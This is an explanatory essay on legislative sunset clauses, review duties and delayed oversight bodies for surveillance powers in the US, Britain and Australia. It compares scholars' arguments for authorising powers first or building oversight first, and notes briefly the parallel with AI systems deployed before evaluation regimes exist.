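# When technology powers are authorised before their oversight exists: the record of sunset clauses, reviews and promised safeguards

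## What it means to authorise a power before its oversight exists

Governments usually do two separate things when they let officials or companies use an intrusive or risky technology. They give permission, for example for police to intercept calls, an intelligence agency to demand records or a border force to screen travellers with software. They also set up some way of checking the use, such as a commissioner, a court procedure, a code of practice or a programme of tests. Often the permission comes first, with a promise that the checks will follow. Legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have spent more than two decades passing surveillance powers with expiry dates, compulsory reviews and watchdogs that did not yet exist. The same is now happening with artificial intelligence. Public agencies try out AI systems, and companies release them, while officials are still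 setting up the evaluation regime, meaning the rules, methods and evaluators used to test a system before or during use.

### Permissions, checks and the time between them

A power is a legal permission to use a technology in a way that the law would otherwise bar or leave in doubt. In Britain, for example, section 1 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA) makes unlawful interception an offence and sets out when interception is lawful, according to the government's explanatory notes. An officer with a warrant may therefore tap a phone when doing so would otherwise be a crime.

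Oversight machinery consists of the bodies, staff, rules, access rights and tests needed to check how officials use a power. A commissioner's office is the obvious example, but the commissioner can check very little without both a legal right to open the agency's files and analysts who understand the systems.

The oversight gap is the time between the first use of a power and the first day its overseer can act. If a police force starts matching faces against a watchlist in January, and the responsible commissioner cannot inspect the system until July, the gap is six months.

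Legislators worried about such gaps often use a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. According to UK Parliament's *Sunset clause*, this is meant to let Parliament decide again on a law's merits after a fixed period. The best-known example is in the Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* reports that sixteen sections of the Act's surveillance title were to end on 31 December 2005, though officials could keep using them in foreign intelligence investigations that had begun before that date. One of the sixteen, section 223, was itself a safeguard that let people sue the US government for wilful violations of surveillance law, so the expiry date would have removed that remedy along with the powers.

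Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, describes a sunset clause as a change of presumption. A permanent law continues if legislators do nothing, whereas a law with a sunset clause expires. In the US, the clause also changes how many votes critics need. A president who wants to keep a permanent power will veto its repeal, so Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to end it, but a simple majority is enough to let a temporary power expire. However, legislators can renew a power without reconsidering it, through a clean extension that changes only the expiry date. Congress passed two of these while members were still debating a fuller Patriot Act bill, moving the expiry date first to 3 February 2006 and then to 10 March.

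A review clause is weaker than a clause that makes a power expire, because it only requires a report on the power by a set date. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018) counts a clause that triggers a review as one form of sunset clause. This usage is common, but it hides the most important difference, which is what happens if nobody acts. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which replaced much of RIPA, obliged the Secretary of State to report on its operation about six years after it passed. The powers would have continued even if the minister had missed the deadline.

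An interim authorisation is a temporary legal basis that lawmakers intend to replace with a permanent law. In 2021, for example, the EU adopted a regulation that let messaging and email services keep scanning for child sexual abuse material, despite EU rules on the confidentiality of communications, while legislators negotiated permanent rules.

Commencement is when an enacted provision takes legal effect, which can be long after enactment. Ministers may choose the date, as UK Parliament's *Coming into force* explains. A bill with no commencement provision takes effect on Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, according to Erskine May's *Commencement*. Parliament passed RIPA in July 2000, and Part III of the Act allowed officials to demand the disclosure of encrypted data. A Home Office order, *The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (Commencement No. 4) Order 2007*, brought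 Part III into force only on 1 October 2007, together with the provisions for scrutinising it. The Home Office told the trade publication SC Magazine that it had held Part III back until Parliament could consider and approve a code of practice. Late commencement can therefore close an oversight gap by delaying the power.

A power lapses when it expires because the legislature did not renew it in time. Section 702, a US power to collect foreigners' communications, lapsed in June 2026 after attempts to extend it temporarily failed with members of both parties opposed, as ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported. In mid-July, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026), Congress did not appear to be in a hurry to restore it. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) found disagreement about what a lapse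 does in practice.

### Three laws that recur

Two of the three laws build on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA. *Extending Patriot Act Powers*, an interview between Waxman and Masters, describes the resulting two tiers of American surveillance law. To monitor a criminal suspect, the government must show a judge probable cause that the suspect has committed a crime. To monitor spies and agents of foreign terrorist organisations, it must meet a lower standard before a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court).

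The Senate and the House passed separate versions of the Patriot Act on 11 and 12 October 2001, and both had approved the final text by 25 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism*. Section 215 of the act widened the FBI's power to obtain business records. Until then, the FBI could ask the FISA court only for the records of hotels, motels, vehicle rental firms and storage facilities, and it had to give specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. US Congress' *Public Law 107-56* (2001) extended the power to "any tangible things" held by anyone, and the FBI had only to state that it wanted them for an authorised intelligence or terrorism investigation. Whoever handed over the records could not tell others about it.

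The Bush administration wanted to drop the court and let the Attorney General demand records directly, arguing that the paperwork made the old power useless in most investigations (the government had used it fewer than five times). The House Judiciary Committee kept the court, so Congress expected a FISA judge or specially designated magistrate to approve each application, though the judge had to grant any that met the Act's modest requirements. The Attorney General also had to report to Congress twice a year, "fully" informing the intelligence committees and giving the judiciary committees counts of applications and of orders granted, modified or denied. As enacted, the reporting provisions cited section 402 of FISA, which deals with devices that log phone numbers, instead of section 501, which contained the records power, apparently because of a drafting error.

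The FISA Amendments Act of 2008 created Section 702, which let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorise, for up to a year at a time, surveillance of foreigners whom officials reasonably believed to be outside the United States. It also obliged American communications companies to help. The FISA court reviewed the government's yearly certifications and its procedures for choosing targets and handling Americans' communications, which the agencies pick up when an American talks to a target, but officials did not need a court order for each target. The Attorney General and the Director had to assess compliance every six months and report to the court and to Congress, and the agencies' inspectors general could carry out their own reviews. Congress set the power to expire on 31 December 2012.

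RIPA was broader than either. The notes to the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* list six activities: interception, the collection of communications data such as billing records, surveillance inside homes and private vehicles, other covert surveillance, the use of informants and undercover officers, and access to encrypted data. Its users included the police, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. JUSTICE's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* notes that they also included many other public bodies, down to local councils.

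An Interception of Communications Commissioner reviewed the warrants that ministers signed. Part IV of the Act, *Scrutiny etc. of investigatory powers*, required the commissioner to hold or have held high judicial office. Other commissioners oversaw the intelligence services and covert surveillance. A Tribunal heard complaints and could award compensation, quash warrants and order officials to destroy records. Ministers had to issue codes of practice, which officials had to take into account, though breaking a code was not in itself an offence.

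RIPA's drafters had clearly thought about the order in which a power, its safeguards and its evaluation take effect. They provided a special 40-day procedure for the Tribunal's first rules so that it would be working as soon as the powers began, as the notes to the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* explain, and they let the existing interception commissioner move straight into the new post. Section 215 likewise relied on a court that had existed since 1978. When legislators put a new power under an overseer already at work, there can be no gap, at least on paper. Gaps arise mostly when the overseer still has to be set up, staffed or informed.

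### How a gap opens

In the simplest case, the overseer does not exist yet. Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001 but did not establish the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy, until 2004. The FISA court and congressional committees were in place in the meantime, but there was no dedicated privacy watchdog.

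An oversight body can also exist in law but have no members. Congress re-established the same board as an independent agency in 2007, but the Senate confirmed no members under the new law until 2012. A lack of money can have the same effect. RIPA required the minister to give the interception commissioner enough staff and technical facilities, but the Treasury had to approve the staff numbers. Even once appointed, an overseer may need time to learn the job. Sir Anthony May, who became interception commissioner in January 2013, wrote in the *2013 Annual Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* that he had initially guessed it might take up to a year to learn the rules and technical systems, and that it had.

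An overseer with a full staff may still know too little. Lauenroth cites secrecy as one reason Congress struggles to write good national security law: members cannot weigh the harm to liberty against the gain in security if they cannot find out how agencies use a power. Under the reporting rules for Section 215, for example, a committee that receives the number of orders granted does not learn from it how many people's records a single order covered. RIPA addressed this problem by requiring everyone who requested, authorised or carried out interception to cooperate with the commissioner, which helps as long as the commissioner knows what to ask.

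A working overseer can also lose its members. President Trump dismissed two members of the same American privacy board without cause, and James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, warns that the resulting court case could affect other agencies. This kind of gap is easy to miss because the safeguard was put in place and would appear on a list of promises kept.

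### Four dates and a subtraction

Cases as different as a wiretapping law and an AI trial are easier to compare if the same four dates are recorded for each: when the power was first used, when the safeguard was promised, when it was due and when it arrived. An invented example shows how the dates fit together.

Suppose a parliament allows its border agency to use software that picks out travellers for questioning. During the debate the minister promises an inspector by December. Officers start using the software in June. The government appoints the inspector the following February, but the agency does not open its logs to her until September.

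| Date recorded | In the example |
|---|---|
| Promise of the safeguard | 1 March 2020 |
| First use | 1 June 2020 |
| Promised arrival | 1 December 2020 |
| Actual arrival | 1 September 2021 |

The oversight gap runs from first use to actual arrival, which is 457 days. The appointment in February does not stop the clock, because an inspector without access cannot inspect. The other dates then divide the gap into two parts:

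oversight gap (457 days) = planned gap (183 days) + delay (274 days)

When parliament passed the law, it accepted a planned gap between the power's first use and the date its safeguard was due. Only the delay beyond that date broke the promise. A government can therefore meet its promised date and still leave a power unchecked for six months. We can tell from when the promise was made whether the safeguard was part of the original bargain or ministers offered it later, perhaps after a scandal.

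In real cases, some promises have no date ("in due course"), so one can calculate the gap but not the delay. If the safeguard never comes, the gap keeps growing. If the inspector resigns and the post is empty from 1 March to 1 September 2023 while officers go on using the software, a second gap of 184 days opens, and the traveller has gone without the safeguard for 641 days in all. The date of first use is often the hardest to find because agencies tend to classify it. The commencement date can stand in for it, but this overstates the gap if officials started using the technology later and understates it if they were using it before any law allowed it.

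The number of days before oversight begins does not measure harm either. If officers in the example question 100 travellers a day, they will question 45,700 people before the inspector can look at anything. Whether she can still help them depends largely on whether the agency kept its logs.

That possibility of looking back is one reason people can reasonably disagree about how much a gap matters. Another is that the evidence an overseer would have produced is missing. In July 2005 analysts at the Heritage Foundation (2005) urged Congress to renew the Patriot Act's expiring sections, partly because there were "no documented abuses" of it. How much that is worth depends on who was in a position to document abuses and how much they could see. Waxman expected Congress to renew the powers largely intact, but warned that governments rarely give up such authorities once they have them. This entrenchment,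 in which a temporary power becomes hard to remove, would leave a late overseer with less to decide. But if safeguards reliably arrive and can still correct what happened before they came, a short gap may be acceptable for a power that people need now. The questions to answer from the record are therefore whether the promised safeguard arrives and whether it matters that the power came first.

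## The case for authorising first

Supporters of authorising a power before its oversight is ready disagree about what makes this acceptable. Some want the power to expire, so that legislators must decide again once they know more. Others would make it permanent and rely on courts, committees and reporting duties to restrain officials, partly because they think letting it lapse through a missed deadline could do more harm than the power itself. Both groups draw mostly on American law after September 2001, when Congress gave some security powers expiry dates but not others.

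### Letting the power run out

The argument for expiry dates goes back to the first US Congress, which debated whether the Impost Act, a law to raise revenue, should end on a set date. Some members saw no need because a later Congress could always repeal the act. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. James Madison's proposal for an end date won, according to the law professor Gersen (2007) in *Temporary Legislation*.

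Lauenroth makes a similar argument about national security powers. He thinks they tend to grow because judges defer to the executive, members of Congress avoid risky votes, presidents read their powers broadly and guard them, and secrecy hides how officials use these powers. An expiry date does nothing about judicial deference, but he expects it to help with the other three.

Members of Congress who would rather not vote can safely leave a permanent power alone. In a 2010 article on antiterrorism sunsets that Lauenroth quotes, John Finn wrote that "the default rule favors the status quo". An expiry date makes inaction risky, because voters may blame members if the power ends.

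Lauenroth's main example is the Authorization for Use of Military Force of 2001, a permanent law that let the president attack those responsible for the September 11 attacks and anyone who harboured them. When President Obama began air strikes on the Islamic State group in 2014, the leaders of both chambers decided not to hold a vote on the campaign, although the public supported it. Obama relied on the 2001 law, which most legal scholars thought did not cover the campaign. Lauenroth argues that if the law had been about to expire, doing nothing would have ended the legal basis for fighting al-Qaeda as well, so Congress would have had to vote and would probably have rewritten it. Human Rights First's *Myth v. Fact* (2015) counts ten earlier authorisations of force that had expiry dates, including an eighteen-month limit for Lebanon in 1983.

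I find the first half of Lauenroth's prediction easier to believe than the second.

 Members afraid of losing the power overnight could have passed a clean extension and left the hard questions for later.

The expiry date also weakens the president's veto. Presidents cannot strike single clauses from a bill, because the Supreme Court ruled the line-item veto unconstitutional in 1998. If Congress renewed an expiring war power but excluded Iran, the president would have to accept the limit or veto the bill and lose the whole power. With a permanent law, the president could veto the limit and keep the full power.

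Finally, Lauenroth claims that a deadline gives officials a reason to explain themselves. Before Section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2023, the government declassified what he calls an unprecedented number of documents, including FISA court opinions, internal standards and assessments of how agencies searched the data. He also counted five articles with "Section 702" in the title on the national security site Lawfare in 2018 and twenty-seven in 2023. Article counts measure attention rather than quality, and Lauenroth concedes that leaks and internal investigations usually start these debates. The officials who chose what to declassify also wanted the renewal, but the timing of the disclosures supports his claim.

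### Counting the votes

If every seat is filled and every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. A president who wants to keep a permanent power therefore needs the support of only 146 representatives or 34 senators.

Once the power has an expiry date, the president needs 218 representatives to renew it and, in practice, 60 senators, the number required to end a filibuster (a minority's use of unlimited debate to prevent a vote). Opponents can therefore end the power with 218 representatives or 41 senators. Forty senators, the figure Lauenroth gives, would not be enough, because the other 60 could end the debate. Repealing the power over a veto, by contrast, takes 357 of the 535 members of Congress.

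Absences lower the two-thirds threshold, which applies to members voting. The table sets three pairs of votes that Lauenroth cites against it.

| Vote | For–against | Needed to override a veto | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 renewal, January 2018, House | 256–164 | 280 | 24 |
| Section 702 renewal, January 2018, Senate | 65–34 | 66 | 1 |
| Limit on force against Iran, 2020, House | 227–186 | 276 | 49 |
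| Limit on force against Iran, 2020, Senate | 55–45 | 67 | 12 |
| Section 702 renewal, April 2024, House | 273–147 | 280 | 7 |
| Section 702 renewal, April 2024, Senate | 60–34 | 63 | 3 |

Congress voted to limit military action against Iran after the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, which the Trump administration justified partly under a permanent 2002 law authorising the war in Iraq. Trump vetoed the limit and Congress could not override him. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 law, with President Biden's support, but the Senate never voted on the repeal, so the law survived. Lauenroth notes that if the law had been due to expire, the same 268 members could have ended it by refusing to renew it, whatever the Senate did.

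This assumes members would have voted the same way. A member who expects a veto can support a limit on the president at little risk, but may be more cautious when the vote will end a power.

Lauenroth uses the Section 702 votes to argue that the new privacy rules in both renewals might have failed as separate bills, because neither renewal had a veto-proof majority. This is weaker evidence because it assumes a veto that no president threatened in these cases. Members were also voting on the surveillance power and the privacy rules together, so someone who thought the rules too weak could have voted no.

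### Learning from use

Gersen argues that Congress can decide better when it votes on a power a second time, because legislators learn between the two votes. They know little when they first respond to a new risk, and if their first decision is likely to be wrong, a second vote gives them a chance to correct it. If the first decision is probably right, a second vote adds expense and gives opponents a chance to undo a good law.

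Fear makes early mistakes more likely, because people tend to overestimate a danger that has just struck or that they can easily picture. A temporary law merely postpones the long-term commitment until the alarm has faded, and Gersen does not claim that it corrects this tendency.

Gersen also expects repeated votes to make lobbyists more honest, since legislators who discover that a lobbyist misled them can retaliate next time. Much the same applies to an agency asking for a surveillance power. He compares temporary legislation to venture capital, where investors release money in stages so that they can abandon a failing project. Investors can usually set targets for each stage, but he notes that legislators may find this harder. If they set a renewal date without agreeing how to measure success, anyone can claim that the trial succeeded.

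Overseers may also need to see a power in use to learn what to check, which is an argument for letting it begin before they are fully ready. Sir Anthony May needed a year as Britain's interception commissioner to learn the rules and systems, even with a working system to study. Congress created the Section 702 power in 2008, and in January 2018 it required procedures for searching the collected data for Americans' communications. After revelations of errors and abuse at the FBI, the 2024 renewal added requirements for written justifications, approval by a supervisor or lawyer, and audits. Rules that specific would have been hard to write in 2008, but in the meantime the FBI wrongly searched people's communications.

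Gersen himself sees two limits to learning this way. Legislators may ignore what they learn. Congress, for example, extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers and made it permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. People may also behave differently because they know a law is temporary. If Congress suspended capital gains tax for two years, investors would rush to sell, and the trial would exaggerate the effect of a permanent cut.

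Officials have a similar incentive to act cautiously before a renewal vote. Lauenroth counts that caution as a benefit of expiry dates, but it also means legislators may see a more careful agency than they will get if they make the power permanent. Trial periods may change the public too. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) treats temporary law as a kind of nudge. If that is right, people may get used to a power while legislators are supposedly still testing it. Kysar (2011) goes further and denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

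### Making the power permanent

Supporters of permanent powers see waiting as the greater danger. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) defends judges who defer to the executive in wartime and other emergencies. It argues that the government must be able to act quickly when the stakes are high, and that the security gained can justify a greater risk of abuse. The paper is about courts rather than expiry dates, but it disputes a belief that many supporters of expiry dates hold, that emergency powers only ever grow.

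The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* describes a ratchet effect, in which "temporary" measures become entrenched and government expands with each crisis. Posner and Vermeule object that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets powers grow but not shrink. They think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than a series of emergencies does. They also point out that individual rights have expanded over time, which is hard to reconcile with a ratchet that only removes them.

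The veto is a plausible candidate for the missing mechanism. Neal Katyal, whom Lauenroth quotes, describes a "ratchet-and-lock scheme" in which a president reads a vague law broadly, the courts defer, and the veto prevents Congress from reversing the reading. Congress can therefore grant a power far more easily than it can take it back. This would explain why American statutory powers are hard to remove, but not why a British one would be, since Britain has no presidential veto. It also does not show that the powers are excessive.

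Posner and Vermeule's *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004) argues that new laws after an attack may reflect new information rather than panic. Airline security before September 2001 assumed that hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly a plane, and stricter rules made sense once the attacks had disproved this. The paper also argues that emergencies can dislodge bad arrangements, and credits the Civil War with emancipation and the Depression with social security.

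Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, tests the charge of panic on three laws, and finds that the executive got substantially less than it asked for each time:

- Three days after the September 11 attacks, Congress refused to let the president use force to pre-empt any future "terrorism or aggression" and limited him to those connected with the attacks.
- The Bush administration wanted to detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds without judicial review. The Patriot Act allowed seven days, with a right to review.
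- After the London bombings of July 2005, the British government tried to extend the detention of terrorism suspects from fourteen days to ninety, and lost crucial votes in the Commons.

Vermeule admits that some of the requests were opening bids, so the fact that lawmakers granted less than was requested is poor evidence that they granted the right amount. He claims only that emergencies do not consistently push lawmakers into granting too much. The other side can also point to the Patriot Act. House Republicans kept its expiry dates over vehement objections from the president's negotiators, who evidently thought the dates would matter.

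Stimson and McNeill (2011) make the practical case for permanence in *Letting PATRIOT Act Provisions Expire Would Be Irresponsible*, written for the Heritage Foundation three weeks before three surveillance powers were due to expire. The first was the roving wiretap, an order that follows a suspect from phone to phone. Criminal investigators had used such orders since the mid-1980s, but agents pursuing spies and terrorists got them only in 2001, the kind of delay that supporters of early authorisation want to avoid. The FBI had used the power about 140 times by September 2009. The second, Section 215, allowed investigators to obtain business records. The third allowed surveillance of foreign terrorists acting alone, and the FBI had never used it.

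Stimson and McNeill argued that the existing checks were enough and saw little evidence of misuse. The FISA court had to approve Section 215 orders, recipients could appeal against them, and requests touching on free expression, such as those for library records, needed extra approval. In June 2013, however, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, under orders from that same court. Judges had approved the collection, but the public could not object to it without knowing about it. Two years later, Congress let the provision expire.

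Deadlines have drawbacks even when everyone agrees that the power should continue. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that a bill that merely changes a date still takes up valuable time in both chambers, and that missed deadlines cause avoidable controversy. Gersen doubts that temporary laws are more burdensome overall, because opponents may campaign against a permanent law every year, forcing its supporters to defend it, whereas few people bother to attack a law that will expire in three years anyway.

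### Gridlock and overreach

One objection Lauenroth considers to his own proposal is that Congress may be too dysfunctional to renew even a power it needs. He accepts that Congress regularly fails to pass budgets on time, and that losing a surveillance power could be far more serious than closing the national parks. But he thinks it reasonable that such a power should need a majority, and notes that the framers of the Constitution made agreement difficult on purpose. He suggests choosing expiry dates with elections in mind, but he does not settle whether they should fall near an election or far from one.

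A majority may not be enough to renew a power. By Lauenroth's own account, a filibuster lets a minority of senators stop a renewal. A minority also blocked House leaders in February 2011, when they tried to extend the three Patriot Act-era powers through a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority. The vote was 277 to 148, seven short. House leaders could still try again under the ordinary rules, but a senator facing a filibuster has no such easy alternative. The appeal to majority rule therefore answers the objection only where a simple majority can bring the renewal to a vote.

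The other objection, made by the legal scholar Emily Berman and others, is that expiry dates make excessive powers easier to pass. Lauenroth replies that they are mistaking correlation for cause. He argues that Congress overreacts to disasters and sometimes adds an expiry date because it suspects it is overreacting. In his view, it also overreacts without one, as with the war authorisations of 2001 and 2002. Those two laws show that Congress can overreach without an expiry date, but a date may still help some excessive powers to pass.

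Gersen's theory gives some reason to think that it does. He values a law that brings a benefit *v* each year as

*v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* + …

where δ is the share of its value that a benefit keeps for each year people must wait for it. If the law lasts forever, the total is *v*/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, a permanent law is worth 10*v* and a four-year law about 3.4*v*. The same sum can measure what opponents stand to lose, so they have about a third as much reason to fight a power that lasts four years.

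That holds only if they believe the power will end. If they are certain that Congress will renew it forever, the loss is 10*v* with or without an expiry date, and they should fight just as hard. Expiry dates should therefore make overreach easiest when legislators underestimate the chance of renewal.

### Which premises can be tested

Much of this disagreement is about how legislators and officials behave, which can be checked against the record. Lauenroth's argument holds only if Congress uses deadlines to demand information, change the law and sometimes refuse renewal. A long run of extensions without amendment would count against it. Gersen called this a critical question in 2007, but he had only scattered examples, and they conflicted.

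The case for permanent powers depends on courts and committees catching misuse without the pressure of a deadline. If leaks and journalists uncover most of it, the checks on which Stimson and McNeill relied are too weak. The claim that powers do not ratchet upwards can also be tested, but only with carefully chosen cases. *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cites the privacy protections in the 2006 Patriot Act renewal as proof that later laws temper emergency ones. Congress passed that renewal because parts of the Act were about to expire, so it cannot show that permanent powers correct themselves.

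If authorising first helps lawmakers learn, later rules should fix faults that the original drafters missed, and the evidence should reach overseers before the renewal vote. The harm from waiting is harder to measure. The roughly 140 orders for roving wiretaps suggest that delay would have hindered investigators to some degree, but the count does not show how many of those orders mattered. In hindsight, postponing the unused power against lone terrorists would have done no harm, but its supporters valued it as insurance.

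Evidence cannot settle how much privacy people should give up for a small reduction in the risk of an attack, or who should lose out when Congress is evenly divided, officials or the people they watch.

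## The case for building oversight first

Supporters of early authorisation often offer an expiry date in exchange for speed, so that officials get the power now and legislators review it later. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that this is a bad arrangement for anyone worried about civil liberties, because the later review is rarely meaningful and the promise of it helps excessive laws pass.

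### Why the second vote changes little

Supporters of expiry dates expect legislators to be calmer when they vote again. Vermeule relied on a similar idea when he counted only laws from the first year after each attack as emergency lawmaking, partly because "emotions decay". Berman thinks hopes for the second vote rest on several false assumptions about how the world will have changed by then.

The first renewal of the Patriot Act supports her point about calm. In December 2005, more than four years after the September 11 attacks, Senator John Sununu told colleagues that the debate was "fraught with emotion", according to the Congressional Record's *PATRIOT Act Reauthorization* (2005).

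Years without an attack did not help the critics either. In Senate testimony that May, McCarthy (2005) treated the absence of attacks since 2001 as proof that the Act worked, and compared the Act to a vaccine that nobody would abandon after three or four years without an outbreak. This argument is hard to refute, because supporters could also have cited a new attack as a reason to keep the powers. The Australian government similarly argued in 2014 that the growing threat from Iraq and Syria justified keeping its powers.

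In May 2011, weeks after American forces killed Osama bin Laden, Representative Jared Polis urged the House to look closely at the remaining temporary powers before extending them again. If any event should have cooled the argument, it was bin Laden's death, but the Congressional Record (2011) records Polis's objection that the terms of the debate ruled out a vote on a reform proposal by his colleague John Conyers.

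Information leaked by Snowden moved Congress to act. Two years after the leaks, the USA FREEDOM Act settled the controversy over the bulk collection of phone records. Lawfare credits the expiry date with forcing that decision, since the programme might otherwise have stayed in place while the argument continued. This was a success for expiry dates, but it depended on a leak of classified documents.

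Berman's other explanation is the president's outsized role in counterterrorism policy. Legislators rely mostly on officials to tell them how a power has been used. In 2005 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the FBI for records of its use of the Patriot Act just as Congress announced its renewal hearings. The hearings ended in June, but a judge did not order the FBI to release or account for thousands of pages until November, when a final vote was expected within days, as EPIC reported. Members of Congress may have seen classified material that the public had not, so the episode is better evidence about the public debate than about what Congress knew.

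The executive can also influence what people argue about. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained that the Bush administration had turned the 2005 negotiations into a quarrel over whether to extend some powers for four years or seven, to avoid real limits on them. The ACLU was campaigning against the bill, so its account of the motives is partisan. Still, the length of an extension is easy to negotiate, and both sides can claim a win without changing the power itself.

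Lauenroth's example of Section 702 points the other way, since there the deadline drew information out of officials.

### What the date buys

The paradox in Berman's title is that legislators who insist on an expiry date because they fear a law is excessive make that law easier to enact. As Lauenroth summarises her argument, the date leads them to ask how to patch a security risk for a few years, rather than what balance between security and liberty they want in the long run. The later votes do not correct the patch, so it remains in place.

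There is some direct evidence that expiry dates win votes. One House member who later opposed renewing the Patriot Act recalled that many members had supported it in 2001 on condition that some provisions would expire. Those votes probably did not decide the outcome. The House passed the final Act by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, so 146 of its supporters in the House would have had to switch sides to defeat it. But Berman's argument does not depend on the Act failing without expiry dates. Doubtful members could have used their bargaining power to seek a narrower text, and the final tally does not show what they would have got.

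An expiry date can help to pass a broad power even when the president's negotiators fight it, as President Bush's did in 2001. A president can prefer a broad permanent power to a broad temporary one, and a broad temporary one to a narrow permanent one. Such a president will resist the date but still gain from it if the realistic alternative is the narrow law.

### Australia's two sunset clauses

In Australia, the bargain of new powers in exchange for later safeguards was unusually open. In *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013) count only two federal anti-terrorism laws with a sunset clause, and ask whether the clauses improved scrutiny before the laws passed and review afterwards.

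A 2003 Australian law let ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, question people under compulsion and obtain warrants to detain them for up to seven days. After the London bombings of July 2005, Parliament passed another law, which created preventative detention orders. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest, 2023-24* records that the 2005 law's powers were still coming up for extension almost two decades later.

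Scrutiny improved the ASIO bill before it passed. The March 2002 version would have covered children as young as ten and allowed indefinite detention in rolling two-day periods without contact with family. Parliament spent fifteen months on the bill and removed the worst of these provisions. Opponents got some narrowing of the text as well as an expiry date, so accepting an expiry date does not always mean giving up a narrower text.

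But Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, argue that the main problem survived: a secretive agency had acquired coercive powers that historically belonged to the police, without the courts and independent office-holders that constrain the police. They call the three-year expiry date a "spoonful of sugar" and say that the powers would not have won the support of both main parties without it. The opposition leader, Simon Crean, said the expiry date allowed a "test run".

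The test had little effect on what followed. A parliamentary committee recommended renewing the powers for five years, but in 2006 Parliament re-enacted them for ten. In 2012 Bret Walker, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (a reviewer of anti-terrorism laws), could find no real or hypothetical case that required the detention power, which ASIO had never used. He thought the questioning power was effective and recommended nine changes to it, six of which would have constrained ASIO. By 2016 Parliament had adopted two changes that made the power stronger and only one of those six, which ended an officer's power to kill someone evading custody under a questioning warrant if there was no other way to detain them.

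In 2014, before the scheduled review had taken place, Parliament moved the expiry date to September 2018 and told Walker's successor, Roger Gyles, to examine the powers again. *Certain Questioning and Detention Powers in Relation to Terrorism* (2017), his report, recommended ending the detention power and the repeated extensions. It also recommended a questioning power modelled on that of the Australian Crime Commission, which Gyles judged would not need a sunset clause. His view is close to the oversight-first position that an expiry date matters less if the safeguards are right.

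A 2020 bill replaced the detention power with a power to apprehend people and bring them straight to questioning. According to Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 9, 2020–21*, it also lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14 and extended questioning to espionage and foreign interference. The reviewers had an effect, but it took eight years from Walker's report and came with a broader questioning power.

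The latest round looks even more like Berman's trade. Parliament had extended the regime five times by July 2025, when the government introduced a bill to make it permanent. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security described a second bill that only added another eighteen months. In June 2026 the government gave up on permanence. On 20 August Parliament passed the larger bill with a new three-year sunset clause and extended questioning to sabotage, attacks on defence systems, communal violence and threats to the border (Sydney Criminal Lawyers, *ASIO’s “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded*, 2026). Parliament also kept the warrants for teenagers, although ASIO had suggested in 2024 that they be scrapped.

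The date still had some value to the critics. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, fought to keep it, warning that removing it would entrench the powers permanently. The alternative to a date had changed since 2003. When legislators first create a power, doubters who settle for a date may be giving up a narrower law. Once the power exists and the government wants it permanent, a date may be the best they can get. Berman's argument is therefore much stronger for a first vote than for a renewal.

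*Do Sunset Clauses Work?* (PSA Parliaments, 2016), the abstract of a study of two Australian and three British anti-terrorism laws, raises similar doubts, concluding that the clauses did not help parliaments hold governments to account. De Vries and Molloy's *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws* is more hopeful, but only where legislators have high-quality reviews based on evidence. Australia had such reviews, but its Parliament did not adopt most of their recommendations, so good evidence may be necessary but not enough.

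### Correlation or cause

Lauenroth replies that Berman has shown only a correlation, because legislators also overreach in permanent laws. The Australian count gives this some support. If only two federal anti-terrorism laws had an expiry date, Parliament evidently passed the others without that inducement. But those two laws included powers to detain people without charge, which were among the hardest to get through, and that is where one would expect legislators to use an expiry date to win votes.

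The best evidence would be drafting records showing that doubtful legislators dropped an amendment once they had won an expiry date. The Patriot Act also allows a comparison within one law, because only some sections of its surveillance title had expiry dates. If the temporary sections ended up closer to what the administration had asked for, that would support Berman. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Congress may have put expiry dates on the sections that worried it most, which is Lauenroth's own explanation.

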